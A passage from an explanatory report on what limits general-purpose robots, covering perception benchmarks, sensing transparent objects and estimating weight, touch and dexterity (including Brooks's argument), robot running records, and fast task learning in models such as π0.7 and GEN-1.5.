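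Defenders reply that the training data can be much broader than the robot's own experience. The video generator in DreamGen had learned from internet video, so it could show a robot pouring water even though its robot recordings contained no pouring. The company Runway is relying on the same idea for Praxis-1, a model announced in autumn 2026 that turns what it learned from video into robot commands. Runway's technical chief says performance grows with the amount of video. Le Fil Robotique's *Runway présente Praxis-1, un modèle du monde et d'action pour la robotique* (2026) notes that Runway had published no success rates, so outsiders can't yet judge that claim. Video also doesn't record forces, so the defenders' argument is weaker there.

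Another answer is to collect the missing failures. *Physical AI* describes VLAW, a 2026 system that alternates between the real robot and the world model. The robot attempts a task, its successes and failures are used to correct the world model, and the corrected model generates further attempts to train the policy. This raised the real robot's success rate by 39.2 percentage points over the original policy. The result was 11.6% better than fine-tuning on the successful real attempts alone, so the generated attempts helped. But most of the improvement came from the real attempts, which the robot had to make before they could be used to correct the world model.

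## What robots still fail to perceive

In MolmoBot's simulated training, the planners could read every object's exact position from the simulator. A real robot has to work out positions from camera images and sometimes a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view. To pick up a glass of water, it has to recognize the glass, locate its sides to within a few millimetres, and judge how heavy, slippery and full it is. Robots now recognize common objects well, but they locate objects less reliably, especially small or transparent ones, and can often only guess at weight, friction and contents.

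Developers could use compute to train better vision networks, or a robot could use it while working to reason for longer about each image. So far, better training has improved perception much more than longer reasoning has.

### Questions that people find easy

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can reliably answer questions that are easy for people. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, wrote 544 questions in groups of four. Each of the 136 groups tests one skill with small changes, such as a different layout. More than half of the questions come with an image. One asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept a question only if at least one model had got it wrong, and a group only if at least three of four people had solved its original question. Each of 18 models then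 answered every question six times, without searching the web or running code.

On a single try, GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time. A stricter score counts a group of four questions only if the model answers each one correctly four times. On this score, GPT-6.2 Astra got 92.4%, Gemini 4 Neon 85.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 73.7%. This score is more relevant to robots, because a robot has to interpret many images during a single chore.

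Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the tested models' wrong answers. The models usually recognized what was in the picture, but their most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting (23%). An AI model assigned these causes, but a second one attributed almost the same share, 72%, to vision.

Kelly and colleagues also varied how long the models reasoned before answering. The table gives the stricter score at each model's lowest and highest tested reasoning effort.

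| Model | Maths and algorithms, low effort | High effort | Vision, low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2% | 98.3% | 83.7% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57.2% | 96.0% | 84.3% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 95.8% | 97.5% | 81.8% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1% | 97.5% | 66.8% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.7% | 83.3% | 58.3% | 62.4% |

More reasoning raised the average score of all 18 models by 29.7 percentage points on logical deduction but by only 1.9 on counting objects. This is direct evidence that extra compute at run time does little for basic vision, probably because reasoning works on what the network has already extracted from the image and can't restore a detail the network missed. The gain was larger than for counting, at 13.1 points, on questions about how objects are arranged in space, which partly require drawing conclusions from what is visible.

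New versions of the models improved far more. At high effort, the vision score rose from 73.9% for GPT-6 Astra to 90.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 30.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 62.4% for Fable 5.2. These scores don't show how much of the gain came from more training compute and how much from better data or design, but they do show that the weakness isn't permanent.

The test overstates how often models fail on ordinary images, because the team chose questions that some model had already failed. It also used still images that the models couldn't enlarge, while a robot can move its camera closer. But *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses.

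### Pointing to the right place

A robot needs the coordinates of objects as well as answers to questions about them. In *GroundingPI*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026), from the Chinese carmaker XPeng and several universities, trained a fairly small model, with 4 billion parameters, to mark objects in images with points and boxes. They compared it with 44 other models on 34 benchmarks. GroundingPI averaged 73.7%, slightly above the much larger GPT-6 Astra at 71.5%. A comparison with Qwen3-VL-4B, a general model of similar size, shows how much the specialized training added.

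| Test | GroundingPI | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point to everyday objects (COCO) | 84.8% | 82.2% | 65.3% |
| Draw boxes around everyday objects (COCO) | 63.0% | 62.8% | 46.5% |
| Draw boxes in crowded scenes (Dense200) | 74.5% | 65.0% | 14.0% |
| Draw boxes around tiny objects (VisDrone) | 40.4% | 37.1% | 31.1% |
| Point to a place described in words (RefSpatial) | 75.5% | 85.9% | 49.0% |
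| Point to a place for a robot to act (RoboSpatial) | 73.8% | 65.7% | 64.8% |

Scores for everyday objects fall by about 20 points when the model has to draw a box around an object instead of marking a point on it. A point counts if it lands anywhere on the object, but a box has to match the object's edges. Tiny objects are even harder to locate.

Even a good box may not be accurate enough for a robot. If a mug is 80 millimetres wide and the model's box is the right size but 4 millimetres too far to the left, it shares 76 millimetres with the correct box out of a combined width of 84, an overlap of 90%. That would be an excellent match on these benchmarks, but a 4-millimetre error is far too large for putting a plug into a socket. GroundingPI also divides each image into 1,000 steps in each direction, so if the camera sees a metre of table, one step is a millimetre. A closer camera gives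 finer steps, which helps explain why the peg-insertion policy lost precision without its wrist camera.

When Yu and colleagues increased GroundingPI's pretraining from 88 to 221 billion tokens, the model located objects more accurately and the robot policies built on it succeeded more often in simulated manipulation. But locating objects well isn't enough to make a policy robust to clutter. In one simulator, a policy built on GroundingPI succeeded 66.2% of the time when its training included cluttered scenes with varied lighting and table heights, but only 17.6% of the time when it trained on tidy scenes and then faced the varied ones. The other networks the team compared did worse on that second test, and the best of them succeeded 14.1% of the time. Some of these failures may have come from movement rather than vision, since the policy had never practised reaching around clutter.

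### Glass and polished metal

Many depth cameras either project infrared light onto the scene or compare images from two lenses. Both methods assume that light comes back from an object's surface predictably, but glass lets light through and bends it, and polished metal reflects it in other directions. The camera then reports missing, noisy or wrong distances (Cao, Pan and colleagues, *UA-Depth*, 2026). In tests described in *MIR-Depth* (2026), some methods for repairing these readings mistook the background seen through a container for the container's surface, and some of the resulting plans would have driven the gripper into the table.

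A network can fill in part of what the depth camera missed. *Masked Depth Modeling for Spatial Perception* (2026) describes one trained on about 10 million images to estimate missing distances from the colour image and the surviving depth readings. A robot hand tried to grasp each of four objects 20 times. With the network's estimates, successful grasps rose from 13 to 17 for a steel cup, from 12 to 16 for a transparent cup, and from 9 to 16 for a toy car. The hand could not grasp a transparent storage box using the raw readings, but succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts with the estimates. In these cases more computation made up for the lack of a better sensor, because the colour image still contained edges and reflections that indicated the object's shape.

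General methods still have more trouble with transparent objects than with ordinary ones. The system in *MG-Grasp* (2026), which uses four colour images from different positions and no depth camera, succeeded in 35 of 40 attempts on ordinary objects (87.5%) but only 11 of 20 on transparent ones (55%). A specialized system can do better. *TransGraspNet* (2026) reports successful grasps of laboratory glassware and similar objects in 48 of 50 simple trials and 43 of 50 hard ones. But on a standard set of images, the system's distance estimates for transparent objects were off by an average of 3.5 centimetres. A gripper can close around a beaker despite some error, but sliding the beaker into a tight rack requires more precision.

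### Weight, friction and contents

To lift an object with two fingers, a robot has to press hard enough for friction to support the weight. Paul, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PhysVGGT*, give the minimum force for each finger as

F = mg/(2μ),

where m is the object's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the friction coefficient. A 300-gram glass with a coefficient of 0.5 needs about 3 newtons. If water halves the friction, it needs 6.

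Paul and colleagues trained a network to estimate properties such as mass and friction from a single photograph in 0.13 seconds. They scored each estimate by dividing the smaller of the estimated and true values by the larger, so a perfect estimate scores 1. The network averaged 0.66 for the mass of 100 household products and 0.83 for friction in a separate set of 13 real scenes. If errors of that size both pushed the calculated grip force in the same direction, it would be wrong by a factor of about 1.8, and the robot could drop a glass or crush a paper cup.

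How an object will deform is harder to check. Paul and colleagues had no measured stiffness values to test against. They trained the network on values derived from engineering tables and an AI model's estimates of each part's material and hardness. They also acknowledge that appearance can mislead.

Larger general models make similar estimates. For *PhysQuantAgent* (2026), Yokomizo, Miyanishi and colleagues filmed about 300 everyday objects, half of them lighter than 80 grams, and asked models to estimate each object's weight. On the same metric, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.72 and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.78, or 0.81 when software first marked the object in the image. Robot developers already use guesses like these. The system in *CoRAL* (2026) asks a language model for an object's mass and friction, then uses the answers to predict how the object will move.

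Yokomizo and colleagues call estimating weight from images "fundamentally underconstrained", meaning many different weights fit the same picture. A closed milk carton can look the same whether it is full and weighs about a kilogram or empty and weighs a few tens of grams. An average score of 0.8 is weak evidence about performance in such cases, where a wrong guess could be off by a factor of 30.

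### Objects out of sight

A policy that uses only the current image has no record of an object once something covers it. *RoboMME* (2026) tests this in simulation. The robot is shown a video of coloured cubes and the containers that hide them, then has to lift the container over a particular cube. Lifting a wrong one ends the attempt. *RoboMemArena* (2026), another set of memory tests, devotes 11 of its 26 tasks to hidden objects because policies without a memory so often fail when objects are hidden.

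Adding memory helps robots a great deal. *ReflexMem* (2026) reports that Ledger, a system that keeps a running record of objects along with saved images, succeeded in 86.7% of RoboMME's hidden-object tasks, but in only 64.3% across all the benchmark's memory tasks, which also include counting and imitation. On real robots, the policy in *MemoryVAM* (2026) averaged 78% over five settings, while a policy without memory mostly failed when the image didn't show how far the task had progressed. Robots also make mistakes when hidden objects move. In an example from *MemJev* (2026), two rival systems saw containers change places, then lifted the one covering the green cube instead of the one covering the red cube.

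Larger models also clearly help robots track hidden objects. In four simulated tasks that required a record of earlier steps, *RoboStream* (2026) reports success rates of 48%, 80% and 92% with models of 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters. The largest model is hard to run onboard a robot because, at one byte per parameter, it would need 235 gigabytes of memory, nearly twice what Thor has.

### The limit set by the sensors

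Some failures of perception would remain however much computing power the robot had. Let X be whether a milk carton is full, S everything the robot's sensors have recorded, and Y the answer that a program calculates from S. Information theory then gives

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; S),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The program's answer can't reveal more about the carton than the recordings do. If a full carton and an empty one produce identical recordings, any program will treat them identically, whether it runs on a phone or in a data centre.

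This argument is correct, but it covers fewer failures than it might seem to. People answered the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* from the same images as the models, so the images contained the necessary information and a better network could extract it. S also includes context. A carton in a recycling bin is probably empty, and one in a shop is probably full, so a well-trained model can often guess correctly. The limit applies when the recordings fit several possibilities and a wrong guess would matter.

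The usual reply is that a robot can add to what its first image shows. It can move its camera, push an object aside, lift it slightly to feel its weight, or remember what it saw earlier. All of these add to S, so the inequality no longer rules out a correct answer, and a blocked view is not a fundamental obstacle to general-purpose robots.

But each takes time or carries a risk. Yokomizo and colleagues filmed each object for 15 seconds, and at that rate a robot clearing 20 items from a table would spend five minutes filming. Some tasks in *Memory Without Curation* (2026) take longer because they begin with a sweep of the whole scene. Extra views also may not help. The weight estimates were most accurate with about five to ten images and got slightly worse with more, since another picture of a closed carton doesn't show what is inside.

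A robot can learn more by touching an object, but contact can do damage. The robot has to choose its first grip before it can feel the object's weight, and a push that would reveal whether a glass is full might also spill it. In *ShapeGrasp* (2026), robots worked out the shapes of objects partly by touching them. The researchers filled the paper boxes and plastic containers with pasta, partly to protect them from damage, but a household robot would also have to handle empty ones. A robot can also rely on memory, but that may be out of date if someone has moved the cup since the robot last looked.

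More compute could help a robot choose the most useful view or the gentlest test, but the arm still needs time to move. Touch sensors and cameras in the palm could supply some of the missing information during the grasp.

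## Touch, contact and hands

Touch matters most when two hard objects have to fit together, as when a robot puts a key into a lock. An error of several millimetres does no harm while the robot carries the key to the door, but at the lock it keeps the key out, and by then the gripper often hides the keyhole from the camera.

### What happens when a key meets a lock

In the air, the lock exerts no force on the key. Once the tip touches metal, the force rises steeply, as if a stiff spring were pushing back:

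F = kx,

where x is how far past the surface the arm tries to move and k is the combined stiffness of the arm, gripper and key. Suppose k is 20 newtons per millimetre. An arm that aims half a millimetre too deep then presses with 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, and one that aims 2 millimetres too deep presses with 40. The same errors in open air would cause no force at all.

Friction makes the force harder to correct. If the tip lands on the face of the lock just beside the keyway, it slides only if the sideways force on it exceeds the pressing force times the friction coefficient μ. For a push at an angle θ from straight in, this means

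tan θ > μ.

Pushing harder doesn't free a stuck key, because friction rises in proportion to the push. The robot has to change the angle, to more than about 11 degrees if the coefficient of friction (μ) is 0.2 and more than about 22 degrees if it is 0.4. A camera can't show which angle is needed, because a dry lock and an oiled one can look the same.

A force sensor detects much of what the camera misses. *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) reports readings from a force sensor on a robot's wrist as the robot pushed a plug into a socket. The force was zero while the plug was in the air, rose when it touched the rim, fell almost to zero as it slid in, and jumped when it was fully seated.

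The team distinguished two kinds of failure. In a precision failure, the robot can't make the sub-millimetre corrections needed to line up the parts, so the plug presses against the rim. In a force failure, the robot doesn't respond properly to the force, so it may stop before the plug is fully in or keep pushing a key that has already reached the end of the lock.

### Brooks's argument about dexterity

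Many humanoid makers hope to teach robots manual skills from video. In September 2025, Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that this would fail. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch.
2. The data that companies collect to train humanoids contain little or no touch.
3. Robots that learn from these data will therefore not become dexterous.

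The physiology supports the first premise. The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. They differ in whether they respond to steady pressure or to changes, and in how large an area of skin they cover. One type, the Meissner corpuscle, picks up the faint vibration of an object that is starting to slip, so a person can tighten their grip before dropping it. Other sensors in the muscles and tendons measure stretch and tension.

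Brooks also cites an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled in the box, failed to pick up a match that had fallen on the table, and took about four times as long. This shows how much fingertip touch contributes to speed and ease. But she still lit the match, using her eyes and the feeling that remained in the rest of her hand. The demonstration also involved only one person, who had no time to adapt to numb fingers.

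As evidence for the second premise, Brooks cites Figure's plan to learn from first-person video and reports that Tesla's workers were wearing cameras to record everyday tasks. Recordings of teleoperated robots add little, because the operators barely feel what the robot touches.

Brooks expects this gap to matter because of how machine learning succeeded elsewhere. Speech recognition systems, for example, usually start from sound that engineers have divided into short frames and frequency bands, rather than from raw sound. The engineers drew on decades of telephone research into what a listener needs to hear. Images and text also had long-established methods of recording and transmission. Nobody has a comparable way to record a touch and replay it to someone else, so Brooks thinks it is "probably dumb" to expect a machine to learn dexterity now.

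The conclusion also depends on the premise that a robot can't make up for missing touch with its other senses. A robot without touch sensors can still detect some contact. When a key hits the lock, the arm stops short of the position its motors were driving it toward, and its joint sensors can measure the difference, much as the woman with numb fingertips could still feel forces in her muscles. How well such robots perform will show whether this is enough for most physical work.

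### The Robot Olympics

Brooks supported his case with a list of challenges by Benjie Holson, a colleague at the robot company Robust.AI. Holson's "Humanoid Olympic Games" set bronze, silver and gold tasks in five categories, from wiping a counter to peeling an orange. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson thought at the time that home robots were 15 years away. He attributed the limits of current robots to a lack of force feedback at the wrists, poor finger control, no sense of touch, and precision of only 1 to 3 centimetres.

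Three months later, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reported solutions to many of the tasks. The company fine-tuned its π0.6 model for each task, mostly with less than nine hours of data. The robots earned gold in three categories by using a key, going through a self-closing door and washing a greasy pan. They earned silver in the other two by turning a sock inside out and using a dog-waste bag. On average, they succeeded in 52% of attempts and completed 72% of the steps. A standard vision-language model given the same fine-tuning but no robot pretraining never succeeded.

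The company mentions no force or touch sensors in its explanation of these results. If dexterity means being able to do such tasks at all, the results count strongly against Brooks's conclusion, especially since the sandwich task required spreading peanut butter with gentle force. But a person who could open their front door only half the time would not seem dexterous. The 52% is an average over very different tasks, so it doesn't show how often the key went in. The model was also fine-tuned separately for each task. Brooks's main complaint about impressive robot-hand videos was that the skill doesn't extend beyond the task shown, and this experiment didn't test that.

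### The same task with and without touch

A fairer test of touch compares robots that differ only in whether they have touch sensing. Parés-Morlans and colleagues came close to this with the model π0.5. They trained it on 100 demonstrations of each of five tasks and tested it 40 times per task. Without force sensing, it put the key in the lock in 15% of attempts, and its average success rate across the five tasks was 39%.

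Their first improvement needed no sensor. π0.5 produces a movement by starting with random numbers and removing the noise in steps. Its usual training gives it little practice with movements that are already nearly free of noise, where it would learn to make tiny corrections. The team gave it about six times as much of this practice, without more data, a larger network or more training steps. Success rose to 37.5% with the key and 56% overall. When they also supplied the current force and the previous two seconds of readings, success rose to 60% with the key and 66% overall. The change in training therefore accounted for well over half of the overall gain.

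Adding a sensor is sometimes not enough to improve performance. Parés-Morlans and colleagues gave the same force readings to two earlier designs, which averaged 40.5% and 37.5%, about the same as π0.5 without the readings. In *TacInno*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with fingertip touch, using a sensor with a camera that films how its soft gel surface deforms. On four real tasks, the policy succeeded 51.5% of the time without touch and 47.5% with it.

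Li and colleagues' explanation is that most of what such a sensor records is predictable. The gel always deforms when the gripper closes, for instance, so a policy gains little from that signal. They trained the policy to anticipate only the changes that its cameras and movements couldn't explain, which were largest just before contact and at the start of a slip, and success rose to 70.5%. To check that the policy was using touch, they replaced the touch readings in a simulated can-lifting task with a fixed image of no contact, and success fell from 88% to zero. Three rival policies with touch sensors kept most of their success in the same test.

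Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, separated the value of touch during training from its value during operation. On four real tasks, a policy without touch succeeded 50% of the time and one with touch 76%. A third policy, trained to imitate the one with touch while using only cameras and joint positions, reached 72.5%. Training can't give a policy information that its sensors don't pick up, so this one must have learned to make better use of the information it had, or to move in ways that work without feedback. The result supports Brooks's view that training data needs to include touch, but suggests that some working robots could do without touch sensors.

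Large general models can also use touch. In *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision-Tactile-Language-Action Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra control of a simulated arm. The model first turned 40 expert demonstrations of each task into written advice, such as backing off if the gel deforms but the object doesn't advance. It then chose each movement itself, with no further training. It inserted a tube into a hole in 31% of attempts without touch and 99% with it. In one attempt without touch, it pressed down, pulled back and tried again at almost the same angle. With touch, it tried other directions until the tube went in.

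| Insertion | Attempts per policy | Without touch or force | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key into lock (Parés-Morlans and colleagues) | 40 | 37.5% | 60% |
| USB plug (Parés-Morlans and colleagues) | 40 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Mains plug (Li and colleagues) | 50 | 14% | 38% |
| USB plug (Yang and colleagues) | 20 | 5% | 25% |
| Tube into hole, simulated (Wang and colleagues) | 100 | 31% | 99% |

Touch helped in four of the five cases, but even the policies with touch failed at least 40% of the time on real robots. The simulated result is less decisive because a policy with suitable visual training mostly didn't need touch. GPT-6 Astra needed it to do the benchmark's hole task well, but π0.5, which Li and colleagues trained on the same task without touch, succeeded 88% of the time.

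The studies nonetheless give Brooks's first premise some support for robots as well as people. They also bear on the second, because researchers have started to collect the data that he said was missing. For *Spark-0* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 32 people wore pressure-sensitive gloves during more than 100 kinds of task and recorded 1,000 hours of touch. The team pretrained one model with the touch data and another without it, using the same recordings and amount of compute. On a benchmark where the robot had only cameras, pretraining with touch raised the success rate from 52.5% to 71.7%. On a real robot that also wore the gloves, the rate rose from 44% to 52%. *TouchScale* (2026) reports a rise from 22.5% to 57.5% on four real tasks after training on 500 hours of human vision and touch data.

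Together, these collections contain only as many hours as Figure's Index app was receiving in 50 minutes. The gloves are also crude. Each has 460 sensing points, but Chen and colleagues had to ignore 140 because bending the fingers produced false readings. That left 320, compared with about 17,000 receptors in a human hand. A fair verdict on Brooks is that touch data clearly improves robots, but that they can learn more without it than he expected, though not yet reliably.

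### Hands that feel and hands that last

Figure, whose reliance on video Brooks criticized, has since added touch to its robots. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes fingertip sensors that detect a force of three grams, about the weight of a paperclip, and palm cameras that can see an object when the hand hides it from the head cameras. The robot unscrewed a bottle cap, took a pill from an organizer, pushed 5 millilitres from a syringe and picked metal parts from a pile. Figure gives no success rates, so the demonstrations show only that the tasks are possible. Figure says the tasks were beyond what vision alone had achieved, which suggests that it found touch useful.

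A robot hand also has to withstand everyday work. Brooks claims that nobody has made jointed fingers that are tough, strong and long-lasting enough for industrial use. This is one reason most robot hands are still suction cups or simple grippers with two parallel jaws, a design from the 1960s. Brooks's company sells warehouse robots on wheels, so he has a commercial interest in doubting humanoids, but he also has decades of experience selling robots to factories. Figure's videos don't disprove his claim, because a hand can perform well on camera and still wear out after a few months. Touch sensors add to the problem, since they sit where the wear is greatest, and Yang and colleagues wanted to avoid them partly because of the maintenance.

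The shape of the hand can rule out a task. Physical Intelligence could not attempt the gold laundry task, which required turning a shirt the right way out, because its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve. The same gripper could not peel an orange without a metal tool.

### Why animals could outrun robots

Outside the hands, it is less clear that robots have worse parts than animals. In a 2024 *Science Robotics* paper, Samuel Burden and four colleagues compared the power, frame, actuation (muscles or motors), sensing and control of running animals and robots. They found that the engineered parts were usually as good as the biological ones or better, yet animals still had more agility, range and robustness. According to CU Boulder's *Robots can't outrun animals (yet)* (2024), good lithium-ion batteries can deliver up to 10 kilowatts per kilogram, about ten times as much as animal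 tissue, and many motors produce more torque than muscles.

The team concluded that the animals' advantage came from how their parts work together. A thigh muscle moves the leg, makes its own power from fats and sugars, and contains nerve cells that sense pressure. A robot needs a separate battery, motor and sensor, and an improvement in one can make another worse. Relative to its size, one penny-sized robot ran as fast as a cheetah, but it moved poorly sideways and over bumps.

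Burden (2024), in *Why can animals outrun robots?*, adds some exceptions. Batteries deliver power quickly but store little energy, so a runner powered by food could go nearly a hundred times as far as one on batteries, unless the robot can recharge on the way. Animals also benefit from having sensors throughout their bodies. Burden doesn't think this explains why they outrun robots, because he believes engineers couldn't build an equally good runner even with perfect information about its body and the ground. This is a thought experiment about legs, so it doesn't show that a hand could manage without feeling the key.

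Burden gives the example of a tiny parasitic wasp that destroys more than 7,000 of its roughly 7,400 neurons as it matures, but can still fly, find a host and infect it. Moravec equates each neuron with 1,000 instructions per second, so the remaining 400 would be equivalent to 0.4 MIPS, less than the computer that steered the Stanford Cart. Either Moravec's conversion is badly wrong or a suitable body greatly reduces the computation needed for movement. Burden draws the second conclusion and thinks robots could do far more with far less computing power if engineers knew how to build and control the right bodies.

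Robots can now outrun people. In April 2026 a humanoid from the phone maker Honor ran a half-marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human record of about 57 minutes, according to the Associated Press's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). The previous year's winner took more than three times as long. In August the humanoid Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58.

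Better integration seems to explain much of this progress, as the 2024 paper would predict. The Reuters report *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (AsiaOne, 2026) says Tiangong's makers lightened its torso and waist and improved its motors, range of movement and control software. Honor lengthened its robot's legs and cooled its machinery with liquid. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (2026) likewise argues that stronger motors alone won't make four-legged robots much faster, because the robots' physical design limits their speed.

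But the records cover only speed on a prepared course. In its first record run, Tiangong took almost a second to react to the starting signal and crashed into a padded wall at the end because it couldn't stop in time. Roboticists consider such running far easier than folding laundry, according to *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (Popa, 2026). Animals still have the advantage in agility and robustness, two of the three qualities the paper compared.

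### What computing power could improve

More compute would probably help robots interpret what they feel. GPT-6 Astra, one of the most heavily trained models in the world, used touch readings well without being trained to do so. Larger training runs might also teach the tiny corrections that insertion requires, although the number of demonstrations needed rises steeply with precision, and simulators still get tight contacts wrong. A better training method can sometimes teach these corrections without extra compute, as Parés-Morlans and colleagues showed.

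During contact, however, a large network may react too slowly. With the stiffness assumed earlier, the force on a key moving at 5 centimetres a second rises by 1 newton every millisecond after it hits the lock. If one pass through the policy takes 24 milliseconds, the force reaches 24 newtons before the robot can react. Figure therefore uses a small network for balance and contact, with 10 million settings, that issues commands 1,000 times a second. A springy wrist can also limit the force, with no computation. At a tenth of the stiffness, the force reaches only 2.4 newtons in the same delay.

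More computing power can't directly produce sensors that survive daily use, or the data that people collect by wearing gloves that record what their hands feel. Jointed fingers that last for years will need better materials and mechanisms, and long tests on real machines. Physical Intelligence plans to fix its problem with the shirt sleeve by changing the gripper in its next version.

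## Adapting to new places, new tasks and rare events

Even a robot with durable, sensitive hands would have to cope with change. Suppose it starts work for a new family and has to wash dishes in a kitchen it has never seen. Its skills have to transfer to the new setting. Then somebody shows it how to use the coffee machine, and it has to learn the task quickly. A month later, it should still be able to make coffee, and be no worse at washing dishes. One evening a pan may catch fire, which its training probably didn't cover. There is good evidence that larger-scale training helps robots handle new settings and learn quickly, but much weaker evidence that it prevents forgetting or prepares them for rare events.

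### T-shirts and an air fryer

Epoch AI concluded in February that weak transfer was the main obstacle to general-purpose robots, and Figure's Helix 2.5 has since completed just over half of its chores in unfamiliar homes. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports a test of transfer to a different robot. The company had recorded people folding T-shirts with a pair of small robot arms. It had its new model, π0.7, fold T-shirts with two much larger industrial arms, for which it had no recordings of laundry. The large arms have to move quite differently to fold the same shirt.

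π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time with the large arms, according to the news site The Decoder. Physical Intelligence also asked the people who had recorded the original data to steer those arms through the task. These operators averaged 375 hours of practice on robots, and they did about as well as the model. That is a strong result for transfer, since neither the people nor the model had folded anything with those arms before. But the people would presumably have improved with practice, while π0.7 would have stayed at 80% until somebody trained it further.

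In the accompanying paper, Ai, Amin and colleagues attribute the improvement to varied data with detailed labels. A network that learns from good, slow and failed attempts tends to average them, and the average of two good ways to fold a shirt may not fold it. The team labelled recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. The network could then learn from poor attempts and still produce good ones when engineers asked for high quality. Scale alone doesn't explain the improvement, because π0.7 has only about 5 billion parameters and Physical Intelligence found that merging its data sources without such labels gave poor results.

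The company also asked π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. The robot made a few false starts and completed part of the task. It did much better when a person told it what to do step by step. The team then trained a planning layer on those instructions, and the robot did the task without a person guiding it or any new teleoperation.

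After a long search, the company found two recordings of a robot handling an air fryer's basket, along with some related public data. This data may explain the result, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an October article in *MIT Technology Review*. The recordings looked different from what the robot did, so it probably combined fragments of experience rather than copying one. But the search shows how hard it is to prove that a task is new to a model trained on so much data.

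### Learning from an hour of data or a single example

The strongest evidence that scale leads to quick learning comes from Generalist AI, the company behind GEN-0. Its next model, GEN-1, appeared in April 2026. Generalist pretrained it on more than half a million hours of activity recorded by people with wearable devices, then trained it on about one hour of robot data for each task.

| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
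|---|---|---|---|
| Service a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Fold a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Pack a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The rise from 19% to 64% is the clearest evidence that scale helps, because the two figures come from versions of the same model with and without pretraining. The rise to 99% is harder to interpret because Generalist used more data and compute for GEN-1 but also added reinforcement learning, human guidance and new methods for running the model.

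GEN-1 also packed blocks 1,800 times in a row and folded 86 T-shirts in a row without human help. The T-shirt run is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks, because a robot that succeeds on 96.6% of attempts would fold 86 in a row about one time in twenty. To have the same chance of packing 1,800 blocks in a row, a robot would need a success rate of 99.8%. Generalist acknowledges that GEN-1 did not reach a 99% success rate on some tasks, and that some jobs need greater reliability or speed than it offers. The company also warns that a robot that improvises may do things its owner doesn't want.

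An hour of data per task may suit a factory, but few families would record an hour of data to teach a robot to make coffee. GEN-1.5, from August 2026, needs much less. It can use in-context learning, or learning from an example in the network's input without changing the network.

Fine-tuning adjusts the network's settings, θ, often in tens of thousands of small training steps. It replaces the policy π_θ(o), where o is what the robot has recently sensed, with a new one, π_θ′(o). In-context learning keeps θ and adds a demonstration d to the input, so the policy becomes π_θ(d, o). Language models do the same with text. If the input pairs *Romeo and Juliet* with Shakespeare and then mentions *War and Peace*, the model continues the pattern with Tolstoy.

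In Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, the robot's input covers 30 seconds. A demonstration takes up 3 to 12 seconds of that, and the rest holds what the robot has just sensed and done. The company tried ten short tasks, such as opening a jar, working a zipper and taking money out of a wallet. With a single demonstration of each, the robot succeeded 59% of the time on average. With ten training steps on five minutes of data per task (about 50 demonstrations), it succeeded 83% of the time.

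The demonstration can come from a simulator, although GEN-1.5's pretraining included no simulated data. In some cases it can be a person doing the task by hand in front of the robot's cameras. When the team put two demonstrations into the input, one of unzipping a pouch and one of taking money out of it, the robot did the tasks one after the other and added connecting movements that neither demonstration contained.

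Generalist did not train GEN-1.5 to learn this way and isn't sure why it can. One possible reason, which Generalist hasn't tested, is that physical work is repetitive. A packer repeats the same cycle of movements, so a network trained to predict the next movement will do better if it can detect the repetition and use it. The same ability would help it continue from a demonstration.

Generalist describes the tasks as simple and short, the success rates as modest, and the skills learned in context as more brittle than fine-tuned ones. If a chore combined five such skills and each had to work the first time, a robot with a 59% success rate per skill would complete the chore 7% of the time, and one with an 83% rate would complete it 39% of the time. Generalist chose the tasks without checking them against the pretraining data, so some may have been familiar. It compares the process to "reminding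 the model of something it nearly knows". Ten training steps changed the model's settings by less than 0.15%, which fits that comparison. If the comparison is right, a robot can quickly learn only tasks close to what its pretraining covered.

Outsiders can't easily check how wide that range is because, as Newman points out, robotics has no equivalent of ChatGPT that people can try for themselves.

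These results show a clear role for compute. After one large pretraining run, a company can teach the model each new task with a thousandth of the usual number of training steps, or none. But GEN-1.5, like Figure's and Xiaomi's models, also needed an enormous collection of recordings.

### The case against pretrained generality

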